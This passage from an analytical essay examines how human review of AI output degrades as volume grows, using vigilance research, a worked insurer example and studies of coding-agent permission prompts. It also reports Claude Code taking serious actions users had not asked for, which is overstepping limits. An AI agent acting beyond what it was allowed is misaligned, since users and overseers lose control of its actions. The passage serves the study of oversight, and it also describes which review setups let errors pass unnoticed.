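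Mitchell and colleagues cite other findings, including weaker critical thinking and reduced brain connectivity among people who wrote essays with a language model. The brain measurements are early evidence and a poor guide to whether someone will notice a mistake. Performance without the AI is a better test of skill loss, but few studies have measured it so far. None of the studies described here followed people through years in a job that had become monitoring, which was the situation that worried Bainbridge.

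### Too little to do and too much

Monitors can miss errors because they have too much to check or too little to do. Hallsworth calls the first problem the verification burden and the second vigilance atrophy. As evidence of the verification burden, he cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which people who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. One manager described rereading the same material and second-guessing more than usual. Vigilance atrophy affects people who grant hundreds of routine approvals with little scrutiny, although Hallsworth points out that the same person can have both problems on the same day.

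Laboratory results don't show a simple relationship between the number of sources people watch and how much their detection declines over time. When Jerison (1963) had people watch three displays at once, detection got worse from the first signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for hours and found little or no decline, but those people missed many signals throughout.

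The Uber crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, is a clear example of a driver failing as a monitor when she had too little to do. She had one car to watch on a test route at about ten o'clock at night, with no queue and no flood of alerts. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. According to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, the driver spent about a third of the trip looking down toward a phone that was streaming a television show. She looked back at the road about a second before the impact.

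The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her less hard. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

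The crash is hard to attribute to a single mechanism. Complacency seems a better fit than attention that gave out after 15 minutes, since the driver was distracted throughout the trip. The car usually drove acceptably, and she had apparently stopped expecting to be needed. The crash also shows why Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that people monitor well when they have no other task is misleading. The researchers decided how many tasks each person had in the experiment, whereas the driver was given one task and added another herself. This is common enough that *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes disengaging from the road and turning to other activities as a likely result of the vigilance decrement in drivers.

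### From clocks and luggage to text and code

Reading a claim letter or a program differs from these tasks in three ways. Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment, but a wrong sentence stays on the screen, so a reader who stops paying attention for ten seconds can go back. In most of these experiments, people also knew exactly what they were looking for, whereas the insurer's reviewer has to catch a wrong name, a misread clause or an invented repair price without knowing which of them, if any, is there. Finally, many errors can't be detected from the text alone. The reviewer can tell whether the sentence "your policy excludes storm damage" is true only by opening the policy.

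Some studies have used less visual material, but few of their tasks resemble reading. The "cognitive" tasks in See and colleagues' analysis used symbols, such as a blurry digit that people had to recognize as a zero. Thomson and colleagues' task with four-legged animals required people to understand words, but only one at a time. People in a laboratory also know that nobody will suffer if they miss something, which could make them less careful than a real reviewer, although being watched could make them more careful.

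These findings probably apply to text review to different degrees. The vigilance curve is the weakest guide, since mammogram readers who controlled their own pace didn't show it, and a reader of text can have similar control if the employer allows it. The low-prevalence effect has appeared in enough settings, including real screening, that some version of it seems likely for text, though the lack of feedback could weaken or even reverse it. Complacency and automation bias should carry over best, because they depend on whether people seek out evidence that could contradict the machine, not on how a target looks. With text, finding that evidence usually takes extra effort. Skitka and colleagues' students only had to glance at a gauge, but the insurer's reviewer has to find the right clause in a 40-page policy, and a programmer may have to run the code or trace it through several files. If people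 skip a glance at a gauge, they will probably skip these longer checks even more often.

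## What happens to each arrangement when output grows

In most experiments on monitoring, people watch a machine that works at a steady rate. But an AI system's output can multiply within months, while the person who checks it still has eight hours a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. The insurer is a good test of that idea because none of its letters is too difficult for a competent claims adjuster to check.

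### The formula

The number of errors that get past a reviewer is

missed errors = output volume × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same relationship in a model of workers paid to check an AI's answers, and Naito applies it to patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The relationship is easy to misuse by treating the detection rate as a fixed property of the reviewer. Detection depends on the time available for each item, how rare errors are and how long the reviewer has been working, so a change in volume or in the error rate usually changes detection too.

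Suppose the insurer has one reviewer, who works eight hours (28,800 seconds) a day, and 2% of the AI's decisions are wrong. The example starts from 200 decisions a day instead of 240 to keep the figures round.

| Decisions a day | Seconds for each | Wrong decisions | Missed if detection stays at 80% | Missed if detection is 80%, 50%, then 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 14.4 | 40 | 8 | 20 |
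| 20,000 | 1.44 | 400 | 80 | 360 |

If the reviewer could catch 80% of errors at any speed, missed errors would grow in proportion to output. In the last column, where the detection rate falls, they grow 450-fold while output grows 100-fold. Those detection rates are invented, but some fall is hard to avoid when the time for each letter drops from over two minutes to less than it takes to read the claimant's address.

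How steeply detection falls depends on what a few seconds of reading can achieve. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume diminishing returns. In their model, the chance that an AI's draft still contains an undetected error after a review of length r is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance of an error before any review, p∞ is the part of that chance that review can't remove, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Reviewers catch the easy errors first, and each further moment of review catches fewer. If a detection curve of this shape levels off at 80% and reaches 50% at 14.4 seconds, it gives about 7% at 1.44 seconds, so the invented 10% isn't especially low.

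Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, expect oversight to fail abruptly instead. They write about programmers who approve code produced by AI agents, and compare how fast decisions arrive with how fast a person can meaningfully verify them. Past some threshold, they argue, the person has too little time per decision to work out what the change does, and approval becomes a ritual. They don't measure where the threshold lies, and say their argument depends only on its existence.

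The two assumptions lead to different advice for a reviewer facing 2,000 letters. On the curve, skimming all of them catches 20 errors, while reading 200 properly and approving the rest unread catches about 3. If there is a cliff, skimming may catch nothing. Each assumption is probably right for some errors. A reviewer can notice a wrong name in 14 seconds but can't check a clause on page 30 of a policy in that time.

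Catching errors also takes time. If the reviewer needs ten minutes to write up each letter they stop, the 20 catches at 2,000 letters take 200 minutes, which leaves 8.4 seconds to check each letter instead of 14.4. Naito calls this response work. It means that the table overstates how well a busy reviewer would do, and that a reviewer who stops fewer letters will have an easier day.

### When the AI improves as well

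An insurer that sends ten times as many letters has probably bought a better model, so the error rate may fall. Suppose it falls tenfold each time volume rises tenfold, from 2% at 200 decisions a day to 0.2% at 2,000 and 0.02% at 20,000. The AI then makes 4 wrong decisions a day at every volume. At the same invented detection rates, the reviewer misses 0.8, 2 and 3.6 of them. Misses rise because the reviewer has to find the same number of errors among up to a hundred times as many decisions. The true figures might be somewhat worse, since people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets even when they have enough time.

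This effect has a limit. The reviewer can't miss more than the four errors that exist, so if accuracy keeps pace with volume, the number missed each day stays below four. Each claimant's chance of getting a wrong decision that the reviewer misses also falls, from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 5,600.

When output grows faster than accuracy improves, the total number of errors can rise even if detection doesn't get worse. Naito gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because developers use AI, but makes mistakes half as often because its screening has improved. Harmful approvals still rise by 50%, because 3 × ½ is 1.5. Naito argues that where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, society should judge a system by the absolute number of serious failures.

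That standard is fair when the extra output is new, as with patent applications that nobody would have written without AI. It is less fair to an insurer that already had 20,000 claims a day and used to pay people to decide them. The insurer's AI errors are better compared with its adjusters' past mistakes, which may have been more numerous. An agent that sends thousands of emails nobody would otherwise have sent is closer to the patent case.

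### The other arrangements at the same volumes

**A gate with a fixed reading time.** Suppose the insurer sends no letter until the reviewer has spent 144 seconds on it. The reviewer finishes 200 a day, however many the AI produces. At 2,000 letters a day, the queue grows by 1,800 daily, and after one working week it holds 9,000 letters, or 45 working days of reading. At 20,000 letters a day, it grows by 19,800 daily. The reviewer still misses only 0.8 errors a day, but most claimants are waiting for an answer.

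Delays begin before the reviewer runs out of time. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, letters arrive at random and the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use. That factor is 1 when half the capacity is in use, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. At full capacity the wait grows without limit, so the reviewer with 200 letters a day, who has no slack, would slowly fall behind.

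Missed errors can also lengthen the queue, because some come back as complaints and repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which AI cuts the average human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, but a few cases return and need long repairs. Average waits are longer with AI than without it until the arrival rate reaches about 76% of what the team could handle by hand.

**Exception handling.** If the insurer's filter passes on 5% of decisions, the handler gets 10 cases a day at the lowest volume, with 48 minutes for each. At 2,000 decisions there are 100 cases with 288 seconds for each, and at 20,000 there are 1,000 cases with 28.8 seconds for each. The filter gives the handler twenty times as long per case as the monitor has per letter, but that time still shrinks as volume grows. A 5% rate that is comfortable at the lowest volume is therefore impossible at the highest. *Engineering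 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an escalation percentage without the expected number of human cases "does not define an operating policy".

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, treats flagged cases as a queue and requires designers to set the escalation rule and staffing together. If no operator can answer within the time that an action could still be easily undone, the system refuses it. This rule would keep the insurer from sending a doubtful payment just because the handler was busy, but automatically refusing a valid claim is also an error.

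The larger problem is the errors the filter doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 60% of wrong decisions, another invented figure. Then 1.6 errors a day go out unseen at 200 decisions, 16 at 2,000 and 160 at 20,000. If handlers catch 80% of the flagged errors when they have several minutes for each case and 70% when they have 28.8 seconds, total misses are about 2, 21 and 230 a day. The monitor who reads everything missed 0.8, 20 and 360. So with this filter, reading everything is better at 200 decisions, the two are about equal at 2,000, and exception handling is clearly better only at 20,000. With a filter that flagged 90% of errors, exception handling would already be ahead at 2,000, with about 11 misses.

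**A sample audit.** An auditor who checks 200 sent letters a day has 144 seconds for each, however many are sent. If 2% of letters are wrong, the sample contains 4 errors on average, and an auditor who detects 80% of them finds 3.2. That leaves 36.8 errors unfound each day when 2,000 letters are sent, and 396.8 when 20,000 are sent.

The sample is much better for estimating the error rate. When it is a small part of the output, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or about one percentage point, almost regardless of how many letters the insurer sent. That is a lot when the rate is 2%, so one day's audit isn't enough to distinguish a good week from a bad one. Pooling 20 days of samples reduces the standard error to about 0.2 points, but more days can't remove the bias from errors the auditor misses, which would make a true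 rate of 2% look like 1.6%.

Audits also find faults that repeat. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls a year and recognizes a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one year but 69% over three. If the AI misreads the same clause in one letter in 500, the insurer's auditor has a 27% chance of catching it on any given day and will need nearly four days on average. That delay is the same at every volume, but the number of claimants affected in the meantime rises from about 15 at 2,000 letters a day to about 150 at 20,000.

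**Limits set in advance.** The time it takes to set limits depends on how many types of case there are. If the insurer handles 40 types of claim and spends half an hour a month on the limits for each, the work takes 20 hours a month whether the AI decides 200 claims a day or 20,000. The work grows if the insurer enters a new country or starts to cover boats, since each new type of claim needs its own limits.

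Protection can weaken even when the workload stays constant. If the AI may pay up to €500 per claim on its own, 4 wrong payments a day could cost the insurer up to €2,000, and 400 could cost up to €200,000. A cap on the daily total would keep the maximum loss constant, but neither cap prevents wrongful refusals. A person must also handle claims above the €500 cap. If these make up a tenth of all claims, that means 20 cases a day at the lowest volume and 2,000 at the highest, so part of the insurer's volume problem becomes one of handling exceptions.

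The table collects these results. All the detection rates behind it are invented.

| Arrangement | 200 a day | 2,000 a day | 20,000 a day | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor who must keep pace | 0.8 missed | 20 missed | 360 missed | An empty queue |
| Gate with 144 seconds per letter | 0.8 missed; no slack | 0.8 missed; 1,800 more waiting each day | 0.8 missed; 19,800 more waiting each day | A growing queue |
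| Exception handling, 5% passed on | About 2 missed | About 21 missed | About 230 missed | The queue of flagged cases only |
| Audit of 200 sent letters | 0.8 not found | 36.8 not found | 396.8 not found | An estimated error rate |
| Limits set in advance | 20 hours a month | 20 hours a month | 20 hours a month | The limits, and the claims above them |

### Why monitoring might be the most exposed

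The case against monitoring has four premises:

1. The monitor's load grows with output, while one person's time and attention do not.
2. Passing an item is the default, so an overloaded monitor holds nothing up and the overload is silent.
3. Better systems make errors rarer, which makes each one harder to catch.
4. Missed errors give little feedback, so nobody finds out that detection has fallen.

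If all four hold, growth weakens the monitor and also hides the evidence of it.

The premise about load follows almost directly from the definition of the role, in which the machine sets the pace, but it fails to the extent that software can do the checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software does 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% gets done. If output doubles, the share that people check halves and the total falls to 40%. If software could do all the checking, the total would stay at 100%. An insurer can automatically confirm that a payment went to the name on the policy, but it can't yet automate every judgment about whether a clause covers the damage.

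The most distinctive premise is that oversight fails silently, and the invented figures show how complete that silence can be. The manager can count only the errors that the reviewer catches. These rise from 3.2 a day at 200 letters to 20 at 2,000 and 40 at 20,000, so the reviewer appears to be improving. The manager might even notice that the share of letters stopped for real errors has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2% and conclude that the AI has improved. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that the approval records don't help, since a system logs the same event whether or not the approver understood anything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures to expect when many agents work together.

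Rare errors weaken a reviewer's financial incentive to check carefully, in addition to their psychological effect. Suppose the insurer pays its reviewer by the accuracy of the letters that go out. With a 2% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything unread achieves 98% accuracy, and one who catches 80% of errors achieves 99.6%. With an error rate of 0.02%, the two achieve 99.98% and 99.996%, so their pay is almost the same. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct output, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate. In this example, the error rate falls by a factor of 100, so the expected payment must rise at least a hundredfold.

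They also prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy escapes the problem. This more general result is weaker, since it guarantees only logarithmic growth for workers who are indifferent to risk, and the lower bound roughly doubles over the same range, but the direction is clear. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, adds that a firm might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged. Passi and Singh likewise think that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

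*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI. In this model, a better AI always improves the joint result if the worker judges its ability correctly, because the worker moves effort to where it is more useful. If the worker overrates the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. This harm comes from the worker's mistaken belief, so it matters only if that belief can persist.

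The premise about feedback explains how this could happen. The insurer's reviewer learns most about the letters they stopped and very little about the ones they passed. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which, partly for this reason, people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. *The Supervision Paradox*, an earlier paper by Naito, argues that undetected errors also do not trigger the penalties for bad output, so nothing restrains further growth until the risk surfaces as a shock. It adds that repeated exposure to AI output may change what reviewers consider an acceptable answer.

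This premise holds more for some errors than for others. A claimant who wrongly receives €2,000 is unlikely to complain, but if the insurer refuses a valid claim, the claimant may appeal, which gives the insurer some late feedback.

### Objections

The insurer can hire more reviewers. To keep 144 seconds for each letter, it needs 10 reviewers at 2,000 letters a day and 100 at 20,000. The cost of review per letter hasn't changed, so an insurer that could afford it at 200 letters a day can probably afford it at 20,000 if each letter earns as much as before. But everything else about the letter has become cheaper, which makes the reviewers the obvious place to save money.

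Naito doubts that hiring can keep up because a load that grows by a constant percentage each year eventually outgrows a staff that grows by a constant number. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity once delays the shortfall by only 2.6 years. But Naito applies the argument to institutions that anyone can flood, such as patent offices, and exempts those whose caseload limits the volume. The insurer's claims depend on how many policyholders crash their cars, so the insurer is mostly exempt. The exemption doesn't cover an organization whose agents generate their own requests for approval.

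*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) simulates that kind of system, a data-sharing network in which central approvers review drafts. With 5,000 participants, the stricter of two filters would require 37 to 50 approvers at the lowest rate of drafting and 109 to 150 at the middle rate. A per-participant quota stopped one participant from flooding the queue and more than doubled the number of drafts the approvers handled for everyone else, but did not raise the load at which the approvers became saturated.

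Hiring more reviewers also restores only the time to read each letter. If 100 reviewers share 20,000 letters a day with an error rate of 0.02%, each of them sees one wrong letter every 25 working days on average, and so has very little reason to expect one.

Gates also fail when speed targets become hard to meet, so they can't simply be ranked above switches. The gate in the table is safe only because its manager tolerates a queue of thousands. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who minimizes total losses should check a draft only if its chance of being wrong exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the loss from delaying the rest of the queue, κ is the reviewer's skill and K is the loss from an escaped error. As the queue gets longer, θ rises and more drafts go through unread. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the extra work lengthens the queue, and the threshold rises from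 about 11% to 33%. A reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased therefore checks fewer of the moderately risky drafts just as risky work becomes more common.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its official settings suggest. An insurer whose reviewer approves 20,000 letters a day has a gate on paper, but its results belong in the monitor's row of the table. In the gate's row, the 144 seconds of review per letter protect the claimants. Naito makes a related case for capping reviewers' hours and letting the queue grow if necessary, because people can see a queue and argue about it but can't see a decline in review quality.

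Under exception handling, errors go unnoticed just as they do when a monitor is overloaded. At 20,000 decisions a day, the filter lets through 160 wrong ones that nobody at the insurer sees. Adding handlers doesn't help because these decisions never reach a human, and a poor filter can make this arrangement worse than a tired monitor. If the mix of claims stays the same, though, the filter should flag the same share of errors at any volume, so its misses grow a hundredfold when output does. The monitor's misses grow faster than output because the monitor also gets worse at catching errors. But a filter can deteriorate for reasons other than volume, such as a new kind of claim on which the AI is confident and wrong.

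Audits do worst when judged by individual harms. At the highest volume, the auditor leaves 396.8 errors unfound, compared with the monitor's 360, and those letters have already gone out. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly describe oversight by aggregate review as failing because it detects individual harm late. A sample is expected to miss most errors, though, and the auditor's estimate of the error rate is as good at 20,000 letters as at 2,000. Rare errors are a bigger problem for audits than high volume. At an error rate of 0.02%, a random sample of 200 letters contains no errors on 96 days out of 100, so a run of clean audits is weak evidence of whether the rate is 0.02% or several times that.

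Glaring and repeated errors stay easy to see, which is the strongest objection to the argument. A reviewer with 1.44 seconds per letter might still notice a blank letter or a payment of €1 million for a windshield. High volume even helps the monitor find errors that repeat. Take the clause that the AI misreads in one letter in 500. At 200 letters a day, the monitor sees this error about twice a week and, at 80% detection, catches it once every three days. At 20,000 letters a day, there are 40 cases, and a monitor who catches only 10% of them still finds 4. The overloaded monitor therefore spots the pattern sooner than the relaxed one or the auditor, which helps if someone then corrects the AI.

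This works only if the fault is visible at a glance. If finding a misread clause requires opening the policy, a monitor with 1.44 seconds per item will miss all 40 cases. Somebody must also recognize that the caught errors are related and fix their cause, which a reviewer who is already behind has little time to do. An overloaded monitor is still fairly good at detecting crude, recurring faults, but poor at catching subtle errors that each occur once.

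### In what sense "most exposed" survives

An audit leaves more errors unfound than monitoring does at every volume above the lowest, and exception handling with a bad filter can also do worse, so the claim can't mean that monitoring lets the most errors through. It also can't mean that growth harms only monitoring, because claimants wait for months under the gate and the exception handler eventually runs out of time.

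As output grows, the gap between the protection people expect and the protection they get is widest when a monitor checks every decision. At 200 letters a day, the insurer can truthfully tell its customers that a person checks every decision and catches most mistakes. At 20,000, it can still say that a person checks every decision, and the job description, sign-off and records look the same, but nine out of ten mistakes now get through. A gate with protected reading time fails visibly, and an auditor is only expected to produce an estimate. Exception handling has the problem most similar to the monitor's, because errors in unflagged letters also go unseen, but the insurer at least knows that nobody looked at those letters.

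The claim applies most strongly to the fixed monitoring role. A monitor who can choose what to read might handle 2,000 letters by reading the large fire claims and sampling the windshield claims, becoming partly an exception handler and partly an auditor. A monitor who must click through every letter in order can only spend less time on each. Even then, the claim depends on staffing lagging behind output and on errors being varied and slow to find. Monitors may still do reasonably well at an insurer that hires in proportion to output or whose AI makes mostly crude mistakes.

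## Evidence from approvals, alerts, medicine and code review

The insurer example used invented detection rates. To measure real ones, researchers can plant errors or wait for errors to be discovered, as in cancer-screening trials. Counting how often people click "approve" is much easier, and Anthropic has published several such counts for its coding agent, Claude Code.

### What approval rates can show

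Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. The company thinks a rate that high suggests many people click through by reflex, although it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

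An approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands a reviewer catches. Suppose a programmer gets 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for commands that would do damage, and refuses 30. The refusals may include all 10 dangerous commands, plus 20 that were harmless but unwanted, or they may all be of harmless commands. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, but the detection rate is 100% in the first and zero in the second. A perfect reviewer who refused only the 10 dangerous commands would have approved 99%, and would look less careful than the programmer if judged by approval rate.

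The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, but Anthropic also released new models during those months, and a better model proposes fewer commands worth refusing. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting on it, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. They probably do, but there are also more reasons to reject a plan. A programmer might turn one down because it would take too long or uses the wrong library, and the agent then writes another. Judging plans is hardly monitoring in the sense used for the insurer's staff, since objections are common and nobody expects every plan to be approved. The 39% rejection rate shows that Claude Code's users are still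 willing to say no, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they approved.

Users' settings are better evidence of what they think of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks. These users had turned off the prompts for at least some commands, which is a different problem from approving them inattentively. A company that relies on its programmers' approvals would benefit from checking how many prompts they still get.

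### One dangerous command among the prompts

To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, an automated check that replaces most approval prompts.

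The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one blocked a command that the other allowed, and the rest of this table follows from those numbers:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

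Human review would be most useful for the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Testers blocked 6 of those, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. If testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too. Together, testers and auto mode caught 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode caught alone.

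The sample is large enough that the 13.6% has a margin of error of only a couple of percentage points either way. The study's design raises bigger doubts. The testers worked in an artificial workspace where they had nothing of their own to lose. Some may also have noticed the command and approved it anyway, which the vendor couldn't detect because it recorded only their clicks. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often try harder than usual, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

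Planting one dangerous command per session keeps such commands rare, as they are in real work. But one answer from each tester can't show whether a seventh of the testers are careful enough to catch nearly everything, or whether every tester catches about a seventh of the dangerous commands they see. An employer could hire better reviewers in the first case, but would have to change the job in the second.

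Humans also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic says that developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so 50 prompts is not an extreme load. This drop would be expected if people lapse more often, or demand more evidence before refusing, after a long run of harmless commands. Telling these two explanations apart would require knowing how often the testers refused harmless prompts, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they refused 3% of them, as users do in real work, then after 50 prompts they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

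Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomized the dangerous command's position or the length of the sessions, so it's unclear whether the prompts caused the fall. If each tester worked for an hour, for example, the fastest clickers would get through the most prompts. The testers who had answered more than 50 prompts would then include many fast clickers, who might have approved the command at the start too. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, which makes it less likely that the late commands were harder to recognize. But the testers who saw the command late may still have been different people from those who saw it early.

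Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. This gives more reason to doubt the 89% than the 13.6%, because a company can choose dangers that its software is good at spotting but can hardly make 910 people approve a dangerous command. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. Anthropic wrote then that for someone who carefully approves each action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The study of testers compared auto mode with typical manual approval, which may be much worse than careful approval.

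In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking humans to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behavior. But he points out that an 89% block rate lets 11% of dangerous commands run, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

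Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence than it seems, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower the auto-mode percentage.

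### From approving to interrupting

People who stop approving each step may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

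These users moved from a gate to a switch. Anthropic concludes that they weren't necessarily giving up on oversight, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is reasonable, and a useful reminder that people who turn off the prompts haven't necessarily stopped caring.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they look, though. Anthropic points out that someone who approves every step can object when the prompt appears, so they rarely need to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore just replace refusals. Many interruptions also had little to do with errors. In about a third, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Nobody counted the errors that experienced users let through. The people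 who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because anyone who found the agent unreliable had probably given up long before.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9% of turns, but 91% of turns are still uninterrupted.

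Another comparison in the study is more relevant to volume. Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of actions showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanations are that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who grant more freedom anyway. Claude classified the actions and had no access to any human review that took place outside the agents' own records.

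Of all these actions, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". This is the loose sense of the phrase, so the figure doesn't show how many actions a person examined.

### Reminders and warnings in clinics

Doctors had trouble with too many prompts long before programmers did. Electronic health records interrupt them with reminders, such as when a patient is due for a flu vaccine, and with warnings about drug interactions. Here the software checks the person, the reverse of the insurer's arrangement. But most of the prompts don't matter much, a few matter a great deal, and doctors can dismiss any of them with a click.

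*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the warnings.

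Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for these low rates. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many uninformative alerts, on top of complex work, to pick out the ones that matter. The other is desensitization, in which any alert loses its effect as people get used to it. They found support for overload. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. They found no sign of desensitization. Acceptance started high and then declined for only one of the six new reminders that they could follow for long enough. That reminder was for flu shots in people over 65, many of whom had probably had the shot elsewhere by late in the season.

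The number of reminders competing for a clinician's attention in a single visit mattered, while the clinician's total workload, measured in patients or visits per year, had no detectable effect. A manager who looked only at how busy each doctor was would have missed this effect.

The effect is large enough to cancel the benefit of an extra reminder. The median clinician got 3.2 reminders per visit, which at an acceptance rate of 19.4% means about 0.62 accepted. With 4.2 reminders and an acceptance rate 30% lower, about 0.57 would be accepted. This is only an illustration, because the study compared clinicians with each other and did not test the effect of adding reminders. Patients with several illnesses also set off more reminders, and a doctor may sensibly leave some of them for the next visit.

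Ancker and colleagues also couldn't check which alerts deserved acceptance. Many dismissals are correct, so a fall in acceptance doesn't necessarily mean a fall in detection. The earlier research they cite was also mixed. In one study, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitization. But an influential review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

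Timing may explain some of the dismissals. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly closing alerts that popped up when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The reminders in New York usually appeared at that moment, so some would probably have been ignored even if each visit had produced only one.

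### A diagnostic AI that got worse

A monitor may also need to notice when a machine becomes less reliable. A randomized trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested this with 48 physicians and an AI that helped them classify heart sounds. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes how the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 6 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

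If every answer from the AI in the last step was wrong, the physicians could be right only by disagreeing with it, so an accuracy of 58% means they overruled it more often than not. This makes the result stranger, because most of them rejected many of its answers without concluding that anything had happened to the system. Someone who treats each case separately can correct many errors without ever telling the hospital that its software is broken.

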